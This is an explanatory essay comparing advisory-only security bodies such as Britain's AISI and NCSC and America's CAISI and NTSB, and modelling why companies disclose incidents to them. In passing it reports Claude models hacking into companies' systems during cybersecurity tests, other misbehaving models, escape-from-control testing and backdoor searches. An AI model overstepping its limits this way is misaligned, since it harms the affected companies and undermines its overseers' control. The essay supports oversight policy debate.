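# Advisory-only security bodies and the assessment of AI security

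## What an advisory-only security body is

An advisory-only security body is a public organisation that assesses security and gives advice about it, but has no power to approve or forbid anything, give orders or impose penalties. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on protecting computers and networks from attack, is a well-established example. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are newer and do comparable work on artificial intelligence. They test the most capable AI models, often before public release, and report their findings to each model's developer and the rest of government.

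An advisory-only security body depends on others both to let it see what it needs and to act on what it reports. A firm that has suffered a break-in can, in many cases, decide not to tell the NCSC, and a company that disagrees with AISI's findings can release its model anyway.

Legislatures can and do grant a body some powers without others. Describing an advisory-only body as having "no powers" or "no teeth", as people sometimes do, is too vague to be much use because it doesn't distinguish between those powers.

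### Six powers

- Compelling information means demanding documents, answers or testimony, with a legal penalty for anyone who refuses.
- Inspecting means examining premises, equipment or (in the AI case) a model, whether or not the owner agrees.
- Publishing means putting findings in front of the public, including findings that the company would prefer to keep quiet.
- Setting standards means writing down what good practice looks like. Some standards are guidance that anyone may ignore, and some are binding rules.
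- Approving or blocking means deciding whether a product or activity may go ahead. Ordering a change to it belongs here too, since the owner cannot lawfully carry on without complying.
- Punishing means imposing fines, withdrawing licences or prosecuting.

The powers to compel information and to inspect are *information powers*. The powers to block, order changes and punish are *enforcement powers*. A *regulator* is a public body that applies binding rules and can enforce them. Most regulators hold some version of all six powers.

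Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is a useful example because it works alongside the NCSC and the two have written down who does what. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the NCSC lists the Commissioner's powers to assess whether an organisation complies with the law, issue notices demanding information, order an organisation to put a breach right, impose fines, and prosecute criminal offences. The Commissioner also issues guidance, although the binding rules behind it come mostly from Parliament.

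### The vocabulary of AI testing

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data. Nobody writes that behaviour line by line, so even the people who trained a model cannot learn its abilities by reading the code and have to test it instead. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides on its release.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier just because better ones appear. The US government also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks passes a set threshold. The term appears in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency,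 decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a filter that checks its answers before the user sees them. Users who get around these measures have "jailbroken" the model.

A *security assessment* tests what harm a system could do or suffer, and how well its protections hold. These questions need different tests. To find out what a model could do, testers need it to perform as well as it can. If it refuses a request to break into a computer, they learn something about its safeguards but very little about its skill, which anyone who later gets past the refusal could still use. This is why developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements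 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To find out how well the protections hold, testers keep the safeguards on and try to get past them.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out an even broader scope. It included tests of whether models could help with cybercrime or weapons or escape human control, and studies of harms to society such as manipulation and discrimination. The document acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or provide assurance that its safeguards work. If testers find no problem, that may only mean they did not find the right approach in the time they had.

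*Pre-deployment testing* is the assessment of a model before release ("deployment" means putting a model into use). It requires *pre-deployment access*, a form of *privileged access*, which is access to a model, or to information about it, that ordinary customers do not get. Testing early means the developer can still fix a problem before anyone outside encounters it. Testing after release also matters because it can draw on how people really use the model and on reports of what went wrong. An *incident* is an event that caused harm or a security breach, and a *near miss* is one that could have done so but did not.

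### Three advisory bodies

The NCSC is the oldest of the three. The British government created it in 2016 as part of a five-year cyber security strategy, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020). TRANSIT's *National Cyber Security Centre* records that it was formed from parts of the security service MI5 and of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC has no act of Parliament of its own. The ICO memorandum explains that it is part of GCHQ and that its legal powers and functions are GCHQ's. Its advisory role comes from the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets GCHQ "provide advice and assistance" on protecting information to government and the armed forces and, where it thinks fit, to other organisations or the general public. GCHQ can also intercept communications under warrant, but that power is for gathering intelligence, and the advisory function gives NCSC staff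 no right to demand a company's files. The NCSC's clients range from ministries to private individuals. When a serious attack happens, its incident team helps the victim directly and coordinates the rest of government. The NCSC's *Incident management* page tells victims that "The NCSC isn't a regulator" and promises not to pass their details to regulators without first seeking permission. The NCSC also has "limited to no policy-making power", according to Joe Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI in The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*.

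AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, growing out of a government unit called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose founding document for the institute says it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The document adds that the institute will not certify any AI system as safe or be responsible for any decision to release one, and that information would be shared "on a voluntary basis". In mid-2026, the institute's website described it as a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff. It advises policymakers in Britain and allied governments, as well as AI companies, which give it pre-deployment access and a view of how they develop their models. In return, it helps the companies with what the website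 calls their "safety-related decisions", which the companies still make themselves.

CAISI also began as an AI Safety Institute. NIST (2024) traces the US AI Safety Institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The core work stayed much the same. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, calls it industry's main point of contact in government for testing frontier AI and counts seventeen tasks that the president's AI Action Plan gave it. CAISI also serves other parts of government,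 whose experts can join its evaluations. Its disclaimer is less blunt than the British ones and relies on the word "voluntary": companies take part voluntarily, the standards are voluntary, and so are any improvements that companies make to their products afterwards. As of May 2026, Tom's Hardware noted, CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, and a body that no statute has set up is poorly placed to compel anyone.

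### The powers compared

The table compares these three with the ICO and two American bodies that are harder to classify under the definition. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises industry.

| Power | NCSC | AISI | CAISI | NTSB | CISA | ICO, an ordinary regulator |
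|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | No | No | No | Yes, a court can enforce its subpoenas | Narrowly | Yes, by information notice |
| Inspect | With consent | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer | Yes | Federal networks; companies with consent | Yes, compliance assessments |
| Publish | Yes, but not victims' confidences | Yes, where security allows | Yes | Yes, and most records are open on request | Yes | Yes |
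| Set standards | Guidance | Test methods and advice | Voluntary standards | Recommendations | Binding on civilian federal agencies; guidance for companies | Guidance on law that it enforces |
| Approve, block or order a change | No | No | No | No | Civilian federal agencies only | Yes, by enforcement notice |
| Punish | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, fines and prosecutions |

The short label in the standards row is the one that misleads most easily. The NCSC publishes a Cyber Assessment Framework, a structured way of judging how well an organisation defends itself. According to the ICO memorandum, regulators may use it "should they so wish". If a regulator adopts the framework, the NCSC's advice gains force through the regulator's authority, and the memorandum makes the Commissioner responsible for decisions he or she takes on NCSC advice. The NCSC also certifies firms that respond to cyber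 incidents, which is a little like approval, but a firm can do business without the certificate.

### Compelling evidence without giving orders

The NTSB is an advisory body, though critics of advisers without enforcement powers might most like to copy it. It was founded in 1967 and became fully independent in 1975. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* says it was separated because an agency that investigates accidents may have to criticise the agencies that regulate transport, and so should not belong to them. The NTSB has about 400 staff and a five-member board.

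The Board has strong powers to gather information. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the Board can sue in federal court, which can punish them for contempt if they disobey its order. The Board can also order passenger and freight carriers and government agencies to answer its questions in writing by a date it chooses. According to the reference site PolicyRisk, its investigators may test wreckage, impound evidence and take the cockpit recorders after a crash.

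By law, copies of those compulsory written answers must be available for public inspection, and anyone can request most of the Board's other records. Trade secrets get more protection, but the Board may still disclose them to protect health and safety, after notifying the people concerned and giving them a chance to comment. The NCSC works in nearly the opposite way. People give it information voluntarily, it promises confidentiality, and the information it holds is exempt from freedom of information requests.

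But the NTSB cannot ground an aircraft type, write a safety rule or fine an airline. It may make regulations only to carry out its own statutory work, such as rules for its investigations. It can only recommend safety changes, though the law requires a response. The U.S. Code (2011) has a section on the Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations, and PolicyRisk gives the deadline as 90 days. The response may be a refusal, and it may be slow. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them*, acting chairman Mark Rosenker complained about waits of "a decade or more".

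The Board also hears appeals from pilots and others when the aviation regulator suspends or revokes their certificates, so it can overturn a penalty even though it cannot impose one. This judicial role is separate from its accident work, in which the NTSB fits the definition of an advisory-only investigator with information powers well.

### Orders for some, advice for others

Whether CISA is advisory-only depends on which organisation it is dealing with. The June 2026 executive order directed the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue Binding Operational Directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal computer systems. Civilian federal agencies must comply with these directives. Congress has also let CISA search those agencies' networks for intruders without asking the agencies first.

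CISA mostly has to persuade companies. Jen Easterly, when she was its director, put much effort into urging software makers to ship more secure products. The Record quoted her calling on customers to "demand more from our vendors", since CISA could not order the vendors to improve. Congress has given CISA some subpoena power over private firms, for example to identify who owns a vulnerable device, but that power, too, only lets it gather information.

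The distinction between advising and regulating is slightly less clear in government purchasing. Until President Trump scrapped the requirement in 2025, companies that sold software to the federal government had to attest to CISA that their products were secure. A company could avoid this duty by not selling to the government, but that was hardly a realistic option for a firm with large federal contracts.

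It seems better to treat "advisory-only" as describing a body's relationship with a particular organization. CISA is close to an adviser for a software company, but not for the Department of Agriculture, which it can give orders to. AISI and CAISI are advisers to everyone they deal with, since neither can give orders. A government that wanted to strengthen one of them could copy CISA's arrangement by giving it authority over which models government departments may use, while leaving it an adviser to the developers.

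### When the adviser's parent can give orders

CAISI is the hardest case for the definition because it has no enforcement powers, but its parent department has many. Developers may decline CAISI's requests for access, but CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, who administers export controls.

The American scheme is voluntary on paper. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and it states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepted the scheme as voluntary and noted that it has gaps if a major developer stays out.

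Ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which the company had released to the public three days earlier. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, drawing on Axios reporting, says that officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited a national security threat without details and told it to roll the models back. A letter from Commerce arrived by 5.30 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models.

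Lawyers writing in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* thought the likely basis for the directive was a 2018 export control statute that lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had used these "inform" letters fairly regularly for semiconductors, but never this broadly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had relaxed the controls, and access to its models was restored (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

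Anthropic had not refused to be tested. An anonymous source told Axios that the company had completed pre-release testing with the government and "had received approval to deploy Fable". If that is right, the episode was not a penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme. It is unclear whether anything CAISI learned influenced the letter. Under a voluntary scheme, the testers had no authority to approve a release, so Anthropic received at most an absence of objection, which did not bind the Commerce Secretary for even a week.

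The episode does establish that the department above CAISI can stop a model within an afternoon, and every developer now knows this when CAISI makes a request. Besides export controls, the government has leverage as a customer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. TechTarget doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for firms that hold or want federal contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) said that review windows and a "trusted partners" tier could come to feel mandatory to companies over time. The detailed framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what pressure it contained.

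Britain has a milder form of the same problem. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) reports that the bill would let the Technology Secretary, whose department houses AISI, instruct regulators and the organisations they supervise to act against threats to national security. The bill covers essential services, data centres and their suppliers, so a developer would not come under it just for training a model. It was still before Parliament in late November 2026, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

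CAISI is still not a regulator and cannot block anything. If a parent body's powers counted as the adviser's own, almost no government adviser would qualify as advisory-only. But a request from an advisory-only body may not be voluntary for the company that receives it. That depends on what happens to a company that refuses, which cannot be determined from the adviser's own legal powers.

### Where the line falls

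AISI could gain some powers and still be an advisory-only body. If it could publish every test result without asking the developer, companies might trust it less, but it would still be advising. If it could demand the results of a developer's own tests, on pain of contempt of court, it would resemble the NTSB, and a developer that had handed everything over could still release the model against AISI's advice. But if AISI could delay a release by a single week, it would no longer be only an adviser, because the developer would need its permission to go ahead during that week. This is so even though the power to delay is in most respects much smaller than the NTSB's subpoena power. AISI would also stop being only an adviser if it could fine developers or write standards they had to meet.

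A security body is advisory-only if it cannot make binding rules, cannot approve, block or order changes, and cannot punish. It may still publish, set voluntary standards and hold information powers.

A body can have the power to demand information and still be advisory-only. A subpoena is an order backed by punishment, but the punishment is only for failing to comply. If an airline withholds maintenance records from the NTSB, a court can penalise it. Once the airline has answered fully, it has met its obligation to the Board, which cannot penalise it for what the records show, although the regulator may act on them.

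An advisory body can benefit from reporting duties that others enforce. Under existing British rules for essential and digital services, the ICO must forward certain incident reports to the NCSC. The new bill would require organisations within its scope to notify both their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Regulators would impose the penalties for serious breaches. The NCSC would learn of more attacks, and sooner, but would gain no power to tell organisations how to respond.

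## The argument that companies tell more to a body that cannot punish them

The usual case for keeping a body like AISI advisory is that companies will tell an adviser things they would hide from a regulator, so an adviser that gained the power to punish would lose much of the information that makes it useful.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper from a London think tank and several academics, put this view to ministers while they were drafting an AI bill. It recommended that Parliament make AISI independent by law, but said that AISI "should not become a regulator, as this trusted position would be undermined". It also recommended keeping political control over AISI limited so that its relationship with industry would remain collaborative. The contributors included a co-founder of Anthropic and policy directors from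 Microsoft and Meta, although an editor's note says that contributing did not mean endorsing every point. The claim is partly a prediction about how companies would behave, and some of the contributors have a say in that behaviour. They are therefore well informed, but the prediction is also a little like a bargaining position.

The paper does not spell out why a regulator would lose companies' trust. The full reasoning seems to need five premises:

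1. Companies hold information that the state needs.
2. They fear what will follow if they disclose it.
3. A body without enforcement powers reduces that fear.
4. Companies therefore disclose more to such a body.
5. What the state learns is worth more than the enforcement it gives up.

Ministers have since defended the voluntary arrangement mostly by pointing to its results. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same. Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* also reports him saying that the government would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough. By October he was describing Britain's relationship with the US government as "built on trust", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test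 latest AI models, minister says*. He does not claim in either story that companies would say less to a regulator. A minister who firmly believed that would probably hesitate to name regulation as the fallback, unless he meant to give AISI no part in it.

At least one developer has shown some willingness to confide in a government that can punish it. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, says that OpenAI wanted to report several cases of misbehaving models to the US federal government and would propose a mechanism for doing so. That government had blocked a rival's model three months earlier. But OpenAI had already spoken publicly about the misbehaviour, and a company that drafts the reporting mechanism can include the protections it wants.

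### What companies know and what they fear

Few people dispute the first premise, that a developer knows how it trained a model, what its own tests found and what went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, which an ordinary customer could not have learned by using Claude.

The better objection is that companies often don't know about their own security failures. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) draws on an older evaluation in which even the best intrusion detection systems caught only about 80% of attacks. At that rate, an honest company would still fail to report about one breach in five. An advisory body can fill part of this gap by testing models itself. AISI's testers have found vulnerabilities that developers had missed, and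 this work depends more on access to the model than on what developers disclose.

The second premise is also true, but regulators are only one of the things companies fear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists antitrust law, liability and contracts with customers or suppliers among the barriers to sharing security information. Antitrust law matters because rivals who swap information can look like a cartel. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI systems, fear of lawsuits sometimes leads insurers and policyholders to prefer lawyers to safety engineers and to suppress forensic findings so as not to create evidence of negligence. There is already evidence of this in cyber insurance.

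Incident reports can also leak confidential information. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A useful report on such an incident may have to include a lot of confidential material, including the agent's message history, its memory and the tools it used. An attacker could break into a system that is subject to a reporting duty so that the report exposes the system's secrets. Publishing only aggregate figures would not fully solve this, because a company could file carefully chosen reports and work out from the totals what happened to a competitor.

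The Tony Blair Institute's paper says that fines have limited impact on companies' behaviour. If so, taking away the power to fine should not reassure companies much, which makes the second premise harder to defend. The argument still holds because regulators can do more than fine. A government that delays or blocks a model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable, can cost a developer far more than most fines would.

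### The adviser as a route to the regulator

An adviser that cannot punish companies can still pass its findings to someone who can. Its advisory status alone also does not protect companies against lawsuits or leaks. The third premise therefore depends on an *information barrier*, a rule or organisational separation that stops an adviser's information from reaching a regulator except in stated cases.

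The Tony Blair Institute proposed little separation between AISI and enforcement. Its paper would have AISI monitor whether developers keep their safety commitments and report publicly on it. AISI would also share relevant information with existing regulators, partly to help them hold developers to account. Until a permanent enforcer existed, ministers could impose penalties "based on evidence provided by AISI". The Institute did ask for respect for trade secrets and for clearly defined purposes when AISI shares information. But a company's lawyer who read these recommendations together would probably treat talking to AISI as talking indirectly to the enforcer.

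American developers have even more reason for caution. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department blocked it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The tests appear to have had little influence on the decision, but an outside developer would see only that the ban followed the tests. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the department's AI centre, which had apparently been renamed by then, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal channel is a particular problem for a barrier because outsiders cannot tell what information passes through the channel.

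Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which calls for a new British regulator, takes the worry about candour seriously but thinks government can manage it. He would keep AISI and the regulator as separate bodies and strictly limit what information passes between them. He points out that companies already trust AISI not to share their confidences with the competition authority or with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and that financial services dealt with a similar problem decades ago. If he is right, companies can still confide in an adviser when there is also a regulator, as long as those limits hold.

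### A worked example

Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder got past its safeguards, and nobody outside the company knows. The developer can tell a public body or keep quiet.

A company that reports an incident gets help worth H. It also faces a chance r that the report leads to a penalty F, and a chance l that the information leaks to rivals, journalists or people who might sue, causing a loss L. The average value of reporting is therefore H − rF − lL. If the company stays silent, there is a chance d that somebody discovers the incident anyway. The company then suffers both the penalty and the leak, plus any extra penalty S for having stayed silent, so its average loss from silence is d(F + L + S).

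Let H = 2, F = 5, L = 4 and d = 0.2.

| Choice | Chance of penalty (r) | Chance of leak (l) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a regulator | 1 | 0.25 | −4 |
| Tell an adviser behind a strong barrier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Tell an adviser behind a weak barrier | 0.6 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Stay silent, with no duty to report (S = 0) | – | – | −1.8 |
| Stay silent, in breach of a duty to report (S = 20) | – | – | −5.8 |

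With no duty to report, the company would rather keep quiet than tell the regulator, as the argument for advisory bodies predicts. It would also slightly prefer keeping quiet to telling the adviser behind the weak barrier. The two advisers have identical legal powers, so advisory status cannot explain why the company would tell one and not the other. If the chance of a leak stays at 0.25, the company prefers telling the adviser to keeping quiet only while the chance of a penalty is below 0.56.

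Reporting to the adviser behind the strong barrier gives the company a net benefit, not just a smaller loss than staying silent, so the company would report even an incident that no outsider could ever discover. This matters most for near misses, since many of them leave no victim to complain.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Some information in a report, such as how the safeguards work, might never come out if the company stayed silent, so silence could harm the company less than the table suggests. Executives may also report because they think it is right, or may hide things they would benefit from disclosing.

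### Penalising silence instead

The last row of the table shows a rival solution, compulsory reporting. If Parliament required reporting and set the penalty for silence at 20, the company would tell even the regulator, because −4 is better than −5.8. Any penalty above 11 would have the same effect. A government that can enforce such a duty does not need an adviser to hear about incidents.

Economists built the theory of self-reporting around authorities that punish. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard model in which an authority catches only some offenders. They found that self-reporting saves the authority money because it does not have to detect people who come forward, and that those people face less risk because they swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

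An authority can get offenders to confess by making the certain penalty for confessing small enough. An offender with a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 5 faces an average penalty of 1. If the penalty for confessing is slightly less than 1, confessing is the better choice, yet the average penalty is almost as high as before. The numbers differ in the worked example because confessing also brings help and a risk of leaks. In that example, the company would tell the regulator, even without a duty to report, if the regulator cut the penalty for those who come forward from 5 to anything below 2.8.

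This is a problem for the third premise because a regulator can get companies to confess by offering a reduced penalty, without giving up its power to punish. But it has to commit to the reduction in advance and honor it after a serious incident, when the public may well be demanding the full penalty. An adviser behind a barrier can keep its promise more easily because it doesn't decide whether to punish.

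Laube and Böhme modelled a case closer to AI security, in which firms must report breaches to an authority that then advises other firms. Reporting costs a firm q, through paperwork and damage to its reputation. A firm that stays silent pays q plus a penalty S if an audit finds the breach, and the chance of an audit is a. Reporting is worthwhile when q is no more than the expected cost of staying silent, a(q + S), so a must be at least q/(q + S). Without audits, firms in the model never report, however large the penalty.

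If the penalty equals the cost of reporting, the authority must audit half of all firms. For Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, Laube and Böhme calculated 40,000 audits. Raising the penalty reduces the number of audits needed, but an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. Heavier penalties therefore also fall on honest firms with poor detection. Using a companion model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that firms under such a duty may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

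Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so auditing half of them is far more practical than auditing half of German industry, but it is harder to know what an auditor would look for. A stolen database leaves traces, while a near miss during training might exist only in a few employees' memories. If the chance of discovery in the worked example fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the penalty for silence would have to rise from 11 to 191 before the company would tell the regulator. A duty to report seems best suited to events that somebody would probably discover anyway, while a barrier seems best suited to those that would probably stay hidden.

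A duty to report and protection for those who report also work well together. In Laube and Böhme's formula, if confidentiality cuts the cost of reporting to a fifth of the penalty, the necessary audit rate drops from a half to a sixth, which is about 13,000 German firms. In the worked example, the adviser behind the weak barrier needs a penalty for silence of just over 1, while the regulator needs 11. Pustozerova and colleagues note that European aviation rules already combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a different combination for AI, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models.

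In Laube and Böhme's model, a firm that reports gets nothing back, because the authority's advice helps only the other firm. This makes the model too pessimistic about voluntary reporting, since advisory bodies rely heavily on offering help in return. The NCSC helps victims deal with an attack, and AISI helps developers fix what it finds. Without that help, the value of telling the weak-barrier adviser in the example would fall from −2 to −4, well below that of staying silent.

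### What companies choose to tell

Even if companies tell an adviser more, they may tell it the wrong things. According to Ritchie, AISI gives developers "a useful free service", and its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model emphasised the model's increased capabilities as much as its risks. A government institute that confirms a model is unusually powerful is partly giving its developer free advertising. A company could welcome that attention and still not disclose problems that would embarrass it.

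Companies do publish some unflattering facts. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable all listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found. This is decent evidence that companies will let an adviser look for faults and then admit to them in public. It is weaker evidence that they will volunteer faults the adviser hasn't found. AISI's testers found those vulnerabilities themselves, and disclosing one that has since been fixed can make the developer look careful. Reporting an incident that was the company's own fault, and that only the company knows about, is a much harder test.

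The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes a similar distinction. It says reporting systems may work better for "common interest risks", where participants also want the problem solved, or when the system includes incentives such as safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences. Developers share an interest in stopping a foreign intelligence service that is trying to steal from all of them, but that interest gives a developer no reason to disclose that it skipped its own tests to meet a launch date.

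Ritchie points out that a warning from AISI about a new risk could also expose a developer to negligence claims. Before the warning, the developer might have argued that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but afterwards a claimant can use the warning as evidence against that argument. In the worked example, an extra expected legal cost of 2.9 would cancel the whole advantage of the strong barrier over silence. A barrier against regulators doesn't reduce this legal risk unless it also keeps the adviser's warnings out of court. But the risk falls mostly on companies that ignore warnings, and it is not obvious that the law should protect them. A developer that promptly fixes the problem has a good answer to a negligence claim.

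Ritchie's most serious worry is that a voluntary system can look sound while little is at stake and then "fail when we need it most". As models become more dangerous, the findings become more damaging and companies have less reason to invite them. The example suggests that he is right about some cases when the penalty and the leak loss both triple. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering the incident, the company still prefers to report under the strong barrier, and by a wider margin than before, because silence has become more dangerous too. If the chance is only one in fifty, reporting is worth −0.7 and silence −0.54, so the company keeps quiet and the strong barrier fails for the secrets that are both the most serious and the best hidden.

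Voluntary sharing can also stop for reasons unrelated to a company's fears. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned after 17 days. Narayan's answer to such failures is that Britain could regulate later. But in its paper, the Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up, so a government that waited for the voluntary system to fail would face a long gap before regulation was in place.

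### Whether the trade is worth it

The fifth premise is the hardest to test. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if no consequence is attached. Ritchie compares AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits. Even the Tony Blair Institute concedes that companies in other sectors often ignored voluntary codes when nobody monitored or enforced them.

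For Britain, the best reply is that it may not have much enforcement to give up, because most frontier development happens abroad. The Institute's paper argues that blocking a model only in Britain would do little for safety and that Britain could hardly block one worldwide by itself. Early knowledge of what a model can do is still valuable, because the NCSC and others can use it to prepare defences even if the developer releases the model. This reply is much weaker in the United States, where most leading developers are based and the government has already shown that it can stop them.

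The strong barrier also weakens deterrence. If the company in the example stays silent, it has a one-in-five chance of paying the penalty of 5, an average of 1. If it tells the adviser behind the barrier, the average falls to 0.5. The state has halved the expected punishment in return for learning about the incident, so companies have slightly less reason to prevent the next one. That could easily be a good trade if the adviser's warning stops the same attack at four other developers, but it is a bad one if the only company that could fix the problem rejects the advice.

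## Mandate, legal basis and independence

A company that shares confidential information with an adviser because an information barrier protects it needs both the adviser and the barrier to last for years. Ministers or cabinet secretaries can rewrite the remit of AISI or CAISI, replace its director or close it without asking the legislature. In 2025 the UK and US governments both renamed their institutes and changed part of the institutes' work.

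A mandate states in writing what a body is for. The drafters of a security adviser's mandate must decide which risks the adviser covers, who receives its advice, whether it may publish findings that a company or minister dislikes, and whether it should also help the industry grow.

### Which risks are in scope

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". According to the announcement, the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of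 speech", although its founding document had included discrimination among the harms to study.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start, so it may have had little work on bias to drop. It also kept more of its work on society than its new name suggests, and in mid-2026 it still listed research on how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient.

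Dropping a risk still has a practical effect because developers give AISI their unreleased models, while Britain's regulators have no power to test a model before release, as a parliamentary committee pointed out in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. If AISI doesn't check a model for discrimination, probably nobody in the British government will until people are using it. Five months before Kyle's speech, the Tony Blair Institute had advised against defining AISI's role solely in terms of national security.

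Parliament did not vote on the change. Kyle explained it to a select committee chair in *Letter AI Security Institute*, ten days after announcing it.

The United States made its change on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. Its core work continued, but its new tasks included looking for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems and resisting what the administration regards as overreach by foreign regulators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. That November, CAISI published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with leading American models. The comparison may well have been accurate, but readers in other countries have some reason to discount a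 ranking by a body whose job includes helping the American side.

A new remit can also lead a body to renegotiate existing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024, and Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that they had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. The centre seems to have changed its name again since then. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 30 November, the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

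A legislature could list the risks in law and let ministers add to the list but not shorten it, so that ministers could not quietly drop a risk. But the list would then only grow, and a small technical staff would have to cover more and more subjects, including some that no longer deserve the effort.

### Who receives the advice and who may publish it

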